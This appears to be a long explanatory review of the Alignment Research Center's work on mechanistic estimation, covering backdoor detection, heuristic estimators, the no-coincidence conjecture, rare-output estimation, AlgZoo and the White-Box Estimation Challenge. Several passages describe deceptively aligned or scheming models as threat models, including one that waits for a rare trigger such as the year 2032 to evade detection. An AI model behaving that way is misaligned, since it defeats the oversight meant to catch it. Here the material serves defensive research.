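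Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer and never runs the function on other inputs. They have few other examples of mechanistic defences. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats one possible defence, which is to look for logic gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. His formula differs from a simple formula on a single input, yet every gate in it receives each combination at least one time in eight.

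### Backdoors and deceptive models

ARC studied the game because a deceptively aligned model resembles a backdoored function. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the original function to a reliably cooperative model, the trigger to an input with clues that the model is no longer in training, and the attacker to the training process.

The theorem about unlimited computing time probably has little practical use against deception. It does show that detection is possible when *ε* is small, and if a deceptive model misbehaved often enough to make *ε* large, training would come across the misbehaviour and remove it. But the voting strategy works by avoiding a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model would decide when to misbehave by careful reasoning. Fresh models trained in its place might also become deceptive for the same reasons. ARC concludes that the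 strategy probably relies on a flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deception.

The impossibility result may be more relevant. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a punctured and scrambled function, but trained networks are already very hard to read. A defender with the attacker's original key could easily detect the backdoor, and ARC suggests that the record of a network's training might help in the same way. This is a reason to build an explanation while the network trains, since recovering one from the finished weights may be impossible.

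### Unpredictable errors

Mechanistic defences for more complicated functions need a way to reason about structure, which ARC intended its heuristic estimator to provide. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds to the 2022 list the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

The example is the sum of twenty digits described earlier. The digits are the sixth decimal places of √101 through √120, and they add up to 78. Before the estimator receives the proof that raises its estimate from 90 to 90.5, it should put its later estimate at 90. If it could predict a rise, it should already have raised the estimate.

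Write *G*(*Y* | Π) for the estimate of *Y* given a set of arguments Π. For any smaller set Π′ contained in Π, the requirement becomes

*G*(*G*(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = *G*(*Y* | Π′)

This condition is called iterated estimation, after a law of probability with the same form. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires the error in one estimate to be uncorrelated, by the estimator's own calculation, with any other estimate based on the same arguments or fewer.

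Both conditions are appealing but hard to use. An estimator might satisfy the first simply by recognising expressions of that form and returning the required answer. And since both conditions concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, researchers can learn almost nothing from them about what it should return on simple problems.

Christiano and colleagues therefore try an objective version. They take a distribution of problems and some easily computed predictor *X*, and ask that the error average to zero when multiplied by *X*:

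E[(*Y* − *f*(*Y*)) · *X*] = 0

This fails too, in two test cases. For the expected product of correlated normal variables, they prove that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult puzzle. The other case is the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant with every minus sign in its formula changed to a plus. An accurate estimator based on three simple predictors exists, but it sometimes returns a negative number for a matrix with only positive entries, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural estimator avoids this mistake but isn't accurate. They conclude that the objective approach is unlikely to succeed. The principle may still be right, but nobody has a version that helps to find an estimator.

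### Outrageous coincidences

Even a perfect estimator would be useless for a behaviour that has no explanation. ARC's reason for thinking that explanations exist comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote in an essay that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians believe that each digit appears equally often in π, though nobody has proved it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, they would expect there to be a reason.

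Eric Neyman turned this into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits (every gate can be run backwards) with 3*n* input and 3*n* output bits. The coincidence, *P*(*C*), is that no input to the circuit *C* ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

There are 2^(2*n*) inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a 2^−*n* chance of giving such an output, so the chance that none does is about

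(1 − 2^−*n*)^(2^(2*n*)) ≈ *e*^(−2^*n*)

With *n* = 10, one would expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of none is around *e*^−1024. Some circuits have the property, such as one that flips every bit, but its obvious structure explains why.

Neyman conjectures that there is a fast checking algorithm *V* that reads a circuit and a string of advice, then accepts or rejects. Under the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some advice of polynomial length that makes *V* accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice makes *V* accept.

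The details matter because simpler versions turned out to be trivial. ARC first considered ordinary circuits that always output 1. Many natural kinds of random circuit are nearly always constant, so always outputting 1 is no coincidence. A checker could also just try a few inputs. In the final version, sampling doesn't help because outputs ending in *n* zeros are too rare to find.

If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. Neyman's version is much weaker because the checker may wrongly accept some circuits. He suspects that, if true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could ever rule out a circuit that has the property by pure luck. Someone might still find a checker that appears to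 work.

In reply to questions, Hilton explained that the principle doesn't require a reason for every unlikely event. Ten bits can pick out about a thousand possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten should happen for no reason. A later post, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

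None of this is yet about neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, take a first step by asking when a network with random weights behaves like a random function. The answer depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. Two different inputs start with some correlation *k*, and each layer changes it to

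Σ *aⱼ*² *j*! *kʲ* / E[*σ*(*z*)²]

where *σ* is the activation function, *z* is a standard normal variable and the *aⱼ* are the coefficients of *σ* in a standard family of polynomials. The constant term, *a*₀, is the average of *σ*(*z*). If it is zero, the correlation shrinks towards zero from layer to layer, and a deep network gives nearly independent outputs. This happens with tanh. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, the correlation rises towards 1 instead, but subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU fixes this.

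They propose such networks for a new version of the conjecture, in which the coincidence is that no input in some set makes every output negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true. Their result is also narrow, because it relies on an approximation for very wide networks with untrained weights, and the width generally has to grow exponentially with depth. If the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and Neyman writes that ARC might then lose faith in explaining networks and change direction.

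### Matching sampling

During 2025 ARC moved to a goal it could test more directly. Suppose developers have a detector that flags catastrophic outputs, and want to train a model to produce fewer of them. They need to know how often the detector would fire, but if it fires very rarely, running the model on random inputs will almost never trigger it.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The detector then fires with probability 10^−18. Sampling would need roughly 10^18 draws to estimate this. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each one's probability separately, with about 3 million draws in all. Discovering that the conditions are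 independent is the hard part, and the example assumes it has already been done.

The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's general conjecture. In its first form, every type of network *M* has an estimator *G*, and for every setting *θ* of the weights there is an explanation *π*, no longer than *θ* up to a constant factor. Given *θ*, *π* and a tolerance *ε*, the estimator must satisfy two bounds:

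- Its running time is at most a constant times 1/*ε*² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most *ε*² times the variance of the network's output.

The estimator must be as accurate as an average of 1/*ε*² random samples and take about the same time. With *ε* = 0.01, for instance, that is 10,000 samples, each requiring one run.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never extrapolates from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose a network takes *n* bits, its structure suggests an average output of 0, and tests on a hundred different inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2^*n*, because the tests give information only about those hundred inputs. If the network does always output 1, the explanation has to show why.

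ARC's intuition is that sampling can only reveal a pattern that has a cause. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when one would expect 50%. Perhaps its gates share inputs, and the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only ten input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. That figure has no deeper reason, but an estimator with a list of the relevant bits can check every combination.

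As stated, the conjecture has a loophole: the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input *c*, the context, and judging the estimator by its average error over random contexts:

E*c*[(*G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − E*x*[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ *ε*² · E*c*[Var*x* *M*(*c*, *x*)]

The explanation is fixed before the context is known and is too short to list an answer for every context, so it has to describe something more general about the network.

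Someone also has to find the explanation, so ARC has another version in which a second algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation, taking about as long as training itself. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

In the worst case, the principle implies only that the estimators can match sampling. If the output depends on 1,024 effectively random computations and there is time to check 512, no explanation helps much. ARC expects the estimators to do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure, but this would not follow from a proof of the principle.

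The solved cases are mostly ones without learned weights, where no explanation is necessary. In a 2026 post, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, ARC describes methods for three of them:

- the fraction of directions that lie on the positive side of *k* random planes;
- the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula built from three-part clauses;
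- the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones.

Each quantity is the average of a product of many random factors. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time, then simplifies the result, keeping the parts most likely to matter when it multiplies in the remaining factors. It matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on the first two problems, but is further behind sampling on permanents. ARC also has an algorithm for wide networks with random weights. For trained weights, the 2025 post reports only partial progress, on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the layer after it is trained.

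### Facts without explanations

Matolcsi's first post about the agenda, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, describes a difficulty that appears only once a network has learned from real data. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American politics, and nothing inside the network explains this. An explanation of the network therefore has to include such facts as assumptions. But if "the model behaves nicely when asked to" is also allowed as an assumption, the explanation is useless for detecting deception, and Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which assumptions to allow.

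He also worried that a search that rewards deeper explanations could run out of time before it reached anything to do with deception. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity causes both, and the search could waste its time rediscovering Newton's theory. As Matolcsi understood it, people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, but he thought the chance was much lower.

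One defender of the plan replied in the comments that gradient descent already solves this problem when it determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives, and that a search for explanations could copy that division. On this view, because a deceptive model works out that it should deceive, the search would not treat its good behaviour as a brute fact. Matolcsi answered that gradient descent explains whatever improves the model's performance, but the search must reliably explain scheming even when doing so improves nothing.

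An ARC researcher first hoped to postpone the issue, but later conceded that any realistic application to alignment would have to address it, because realistic models learn from real data. He still thought it would be easier to tackle once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

The most detailed answer is the 2026 reply mentioned earlier, which a researcher wrote after returning to ARC. It claims that everything purely computational has an explanation, even how much less often a chess-playing model wins after losing its queen. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation of about the same size, built during training to answer typical questions about the network. The estimator would compute details that have no structure, so nobody would have to decide which facts deserve an explanation. ARC would prefer facts about the world to be simple, like "Obama follows Barack",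 whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

This is a better answer than Matolcsi had in 2025, and it gives a reason for treating his two examples differently. But ARC hasn't tested it, and the researcher acknowledged that it moves the difficulty to earlier steps of the plan. The plan now depends on finding explanations of structured networks that an estimator can use.

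### Winer's five parts

In his overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer divides the whole plan into five parts:

1. mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation;
2. tools that notice structure as training adds it, and turn it into advice for the estimators;
3. a way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot;
4. a mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward;
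5. optionally, mechanistic anomaly detection.

Developers would use the first three to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. Nearly all of ARC's concrete results belong to the first part.

Winer calls much of the thinking on the second part "half-baked", and says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. ARC's best guess is that advice should be some form of compression. His example is AlphaZero, a network that learned games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines all its weights. But running that program means repeating the training, so useful advice might be a series of longer programs that each take less time. Winer says it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find good toy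 examples.

ARC has spent very little time on real inputs. Analyzing a network cannot reveal how often people ask for homework help, so that information has to come from data. Winer thinks relying on data here is safe because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool people, as training may have done to a model's weights. In the simplest case, one knows that the inputs follow a normal distribution but does not know its mean. Estimating the mean from samples and then computing the network's average output mechanistically is more accurate than averaging its outputs on the same samples. Winer says the harder cases have recently become well-defined technical questions, which ARC has not yet got around to.

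Winer considers the fourth part the most neglected. He prefers an AI that helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future judgement. The reward would then have to distinguish making the world better from persuading the user that it is better. He suspects that ARC's tools could be used to train for this if they work at all, but he doesn't expect to be able to test such methods for years.

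## Experiments on neural networks: rare outputs, tiny models and random networks

ARC wanted to do better than sampling before it had a general conjecture about doing so. Mark Xu explained why in *Estimating tail risk in neural networks* (2024). Training controls a model's average behaviour but may do little to prevent rare disasters. The usual remedy is to look for inputs on which the model behaves badly and train on those, but there are far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. Xu wanted to estimate how likely a disaster is without having to find an example of one, a problem ARC calls low probability estimation.

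A failure that is rare in testing can become common later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests in 2025 would almost never trigger the failure, but in 2032 nearly every input might.

### Rare outputs of small language models

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Hilton tested several estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew input tokens from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and asked how often the model would rank a particular unlikely token first when predicting the next one. The true probabilities were between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model about four billion times, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

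One group of methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution *q* that produces the rare output more often than the original distribution *p*. Each input that produces the rare output then counts for *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so an input that *q* makes a thousand times as common counts for a thousandth. The other group used activation extrapolation, which runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal values or output scores, and calculates how often that distribution would give the rare token.

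Both groups of methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This result was awkward for ARC because importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the failure. It works when a search can approach those inputs gradually, as it can with an unlikely next word. That may not be possible if a model fails only on inputs that contain good evidence that it is out of training.

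Matolcsi argued in his post on low probability estimation that a scheming model could wait for a trigger so rare that even an accurate estimate of its probability, such as 10^−50, would be falsely reassuring. A scheme that the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2025 partly addresses this problem. Developers would adjust the input distribution to make catastrophes as likely as possible, while training the model to make them unlikely. A mechanistic estimate could in principle guide the search for such inputs before anyone had seen a failure. But no choice of inputs will make the trigger common if developers can't produce it, as with the solution to a code that nobody can yet break.

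### AlgZoo

Language models are too complicated to explain in full, so ARC also studied much smaller networks. In January 2026 it released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* treats an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of how well the model performs. ARC judges the estimate either by its error for a given amount of computation, which allows a comparison with sampling, or by surprise accounting, the score in bits described earlier. It counts a model as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

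The family that ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks read the list one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons at each step:

*h* ← ReLU(*W*ʰʰ *h* + *W*ʰⁱ *x*)

At the end, another matrix turns the hidden neurons into one score per position, and the highest score is the answer.

The smallest member of this family that ARC describes has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so it only has to point to the smaller one. On normally distributed inputs it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. To explain this, ARC looks at Δ, the score for *x*₁ minus the score for *x*₀, which should be positive when *x*₁ is smaller. Because ReLU is made of two straight pieces, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and in each wedge

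Δ = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

for some positive *a*₀ and *a*₁. In four wedges, the larger coefficient is on the side that guarantees the right answer. The other two contain the line *x*₀ = *x*₁, where the answer should change. There the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network's dividing line is tilted very slightly away from the correct one. The two thin slivers between the lines take up a fraction 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of the plane, or about 1 in 13,000, which agrees with the measured error rate.

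The bits of surprise come from three sets of checks:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten parameters and for whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four safe wedges;
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each.

Almost no surprise remains after this calculation, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation needed to select the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The analysis also led ARC to a version of the network that is always right. Its weights are all +1 or −1, and its two scores are *x*₁ − *x*₀ and *x*₀ − *x*₁.

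Checking wedges one by one soon becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for a 32-parameter model that reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. This roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands the model, though it is less sure of this.

The next model ARC worked on seriously has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what several of the model's 16 hidden neurons do. One stores approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and another stores how much the latest number raised the maximum. Others compute the maximum with one earlier number left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other neurons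 have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of its own design. It also had no way to account for how its approximations add up, so it could not turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the model's accuracy.

ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic estimate for this model that matches sampling. Several readers tried, but none of their analyses produced one. One reader closely fitted the activity of four neurons using the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another found that replacing every input except the two largest with zero raises the accuracy to 100%, and that removing almost any neuron greatly lowers it. The second reader was asked whether this could become an estimate deduced from the weights, and responded by describing the network as a series of linear steps, one for each pattern of active neurons.

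### Carrying a distribution through a network

AlgZoo's models are hard because training has put structure into them. ARC's other experiments start with untrained networks. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step, which he expects to be much harder, is to follow the changes that training makes.

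A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies MLPs with *n* neurons in each layer and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/*n*. The task is to estimate one such network's average output over normally distributed inputs. Earlier theory mostly fixed the input and averaged over possible networks, which reveals little about how a particular network behaves.

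Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the values in each layer by a list of statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal, and are all zero if it is exactly normal. The method keeps cumulants up to some order *K*:

1. At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
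2. At each weight matrix *W*, the cumulants change by an exact rule. If the means are *μ* and the covariances are *C*, they become *Wμ* and *WCW*ᵀ. A *k*th-order cumulant uses *k* copies of *W*.
3. At each activation function, the method approximates the function by a short series of polynomials and uses it to compute the new cumulants.
4. At the output, it returns the means.

In the first layer, for example, each neuron receives a weighted sum of independent normal inputs. This sum is normal, with mean 0 and a variance *v* equal to the sum of the neuron's squared weights, which is close to 2. After ReLU, its average is √(*v*/2π), or about 0.56. The method uses each neuron's actual weights, so the result is specific to that network. The ReLU outputs are lopsided and slightly correlated, so the sums entering the second layer are only approximately normal. Third-order cumulants capture some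 of the departure from normality.

A simple version of step 3 fails. If two neurons receive normally distributed sums *Zᵢ* and *Zⱼ*, the covariance after the activation function *φ* is

Cov[*φ*(*Zᵢ*), *φ*(*Zⱼ*)] = Σ *cₖ*(*i*) *cₖ*(*j*) Cov[*Zᵢ*, *Zⱼ*]ᵏ / *k*!

where the sum starts at *k* = 1 and the *cₖ* are coefficients of the polynomial series. For two different neurons, the covariance on the right is typically around 1/√*n*, so later terms quickly become negligible in a wide network. But when *i* = *j* it is a variance, which doesn't shrink with width, and dropping later terms leaves a lasting error. Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated neurons separately, for instance by computing normal variances exactly. When *K* is odd they also track one extra number that summarises the next order. Without these two corrections, widening the network no longer reduced the error in their tests.

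### The theorem and the measurements

With the corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*^*K*. A third-order table has *n*³ entries, but Wu and colleagues found a way to store it as factors containing only about *n*² numbers. This factorised version gives the same answer with less computation, and their main theorem is based on it.

Sampling needs about 1/*ε*² runs to achieve a mean squared error of *ε*², and each run costs about *n*² operations. The comparison is then

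sampling: *n*²/*ε*²  cumulant propagation: *n*/*ε*²

up to constant factors. For a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, that is a saving of about a thousandfold, multiplied by an unknown constant. The theorem requires independent normal weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. The permitted squared error must be at most about 1/*n*², but must not shrink faster than every power of 1/*n*. The accuracy is an average over random networks, so a particular one may do worse. ReLU isn't a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues expect that the proof can be extended to it.

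They tested the method on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. With two hidden layers, the factorised method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four, it was 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, it was less efficient than sampling at *K* = 4, the highest order they tried. Their theorem implies that the method would be more efficient than sampling if the network were wide enough, but it doesn't give the width required. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spaces sample points more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

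These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations, excluding repeated work on symmetric tables. The advantage is smaller in actual running time, because various minor operations take up most of it. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

For a rare-event test, the researchers changed the last activation function to output 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They compared the third-order method with 5,695 samples, which took about as much computation. Once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695, sampling does worse than always guessing zero. The third-order method had a relative error below 30% at probabilities of around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. This is the best evidence so far for ARC's original aim, but the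 event is very simple. It only requires a single number to cross a threshold, whereas a catastrophe detector for a language model would be another large model.

The estimates can also replace samples in training. Wu and colleagues used them to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide, both with four hidden layers. The training worked, but ordinary gradient descent on samples was slightly more efficient. They suggest this is because their guarantees cover random networks but not partly trained ones. Such narrow networks are also a poor fit for a method designed for very wide ones.

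### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC was confident that someone could improve the method, especially for deep networks, and launched a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions. Contestants write a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling, though Hilton and colleagues strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The contest was closer to ARC's main research than the $5,000 prizes it offered in 2023 for each of two problems about filling in missing entries of a matrix, neither of which anyone fully solved.

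AIcrowd scores a program by multiplying its mean squared error by the share of the computing budget it uses. That share has a lower limit, so inaccurate programs can't win by using very little computation. The final ranking depends on networks that contestants have never seen.

| Round | Network | Prizes | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May 2026 | 256 wide, 8 layers | None | Third-order cumulant propagation with small learned networks added |
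| Phase 1, 18 June to 31 July | 256 wide, 32 layers | $50,000 | Variations of sampling |
| Phase 2, to 17 October | 1,024 wide, 16 layers | $100,000 | Unpublished; cumulant propagation near the top in September |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists score prizes of $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 for Phase 1, and double those amounts for Phase 2. Each phase also has a prize for the best idea, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the Alignment Research Center asks mainly for mechanistic methods and discourages heavy sampling and finely tuned constants, so a mechanistic entry can win this prize even if sampling gets the best score.

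The results of Phase 1 went against ARC's prediction. The budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network, and the best published methods made efficient use of them. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey that a contestant wrote with the help of a language model, reports that several teams independently chose the same 66,048 evenly spread input directions. They also saved work by skipping neurons that never became active. One contestant proved that, on an idealised, very wide network, no other fixed set of at most that many directions, with non-negative weights, could do more than slightly better.

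Reasoning from the weights did worse at this depth. Team Puffi cut the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77%, but it was still about eight times that of the structured samples. The team did better by combining the two approaches. It used an analytic estimate partway through the network to correct the sampled answer, which cut the error by 17.6%. jamesrahenry also compared a basic analytic method with plain sampling at several widths and depths. The two did about equally well at 256 neurons and 32 layers, and in wider networks the analytic method kept its lead to greater depths. This agrees with ARC's theory and suggests that Phase 1 was close to the point where the analytic method loses its advantage.

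The top of the Phase 1 table is less clear. AIcrowd removed two entries with implausibly good scores. The entry that then came first had about a fifth of the structured samples' error, but its author hadn't explained how it worked.

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the next round to make cumulant methods more competitive. This seems to have worked. *Everything we tried*, a September account by 504aldo, a contestant in about tenth place, reports a score about 200 times better than pure sampling using third-order cumulant propagation. ARC's published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, but 504aldo brought it within budget by compressing the contributions of earlier layers. 504aldo also roughly halved the error by estimating part of the fourth-order cumulants from the covariances,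 using one fitted number per layer. Claude, a language model, wrote all the code under the contestant's direction.

The leaders were even more accurate and used less computation, and 504aldo did not know how they did it. According to one participant, the winners were to be announced on 15 November. The evidence about methods is from before that date, so it can't settle whether the winning Phase 2 entries used sampling. In any case, a few weeks of competition could not refute ARC's prediction, which was about the best possible algorithm. But if a method wins only after the organisers change the network's shape in its favour, there is not yet evidence that it can handle depth.

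### Trained weights and real inputs

A random network's weights are independent, so most correlations between its neurons are small and cumulant propagation can safely ignore higher-order cumulants. Training selects weights that work together, so they are no longer independent. Cumulant propagation beat sampling on random networks with four hidden layers and 327,680 weights, but ARC still had no mechanistic estimate as good as sampling for its trained network with 432 parameters.

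Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but leave the details to future work. When a contestant asked why ARC was starting with random networks, ARC replied that trained networks have all the messiness of random ones, plus structure. On this view, researchers who cannot handle the messiness without the structure will not be able to tell whether they have understood a trained network. ARC added that if good algorithms for random networks don't exist, it would like to find out soon and give up on the project. Another commenter expected the errors in trained networks to have exploitable patterns of their own, which would make random networks a poor guide.

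The inputs are also much simpler than real ones. They follow a normal distribution, which has a formula, so the first step of cumulant propagation is exact. With real inputs, the method would have to start from samples. According to Wu and colleagues, Kirsten Fischer and others had already done something similar on a small scale in 2022, training small image classifiers using the means and covariances of real images of handwritten digits. That work mostly stopped at second order. ARC's experiments also leave out attention, the part of a transformer that lets one word affect how the model processes another, so its published method still can't handle even an untrained language model.
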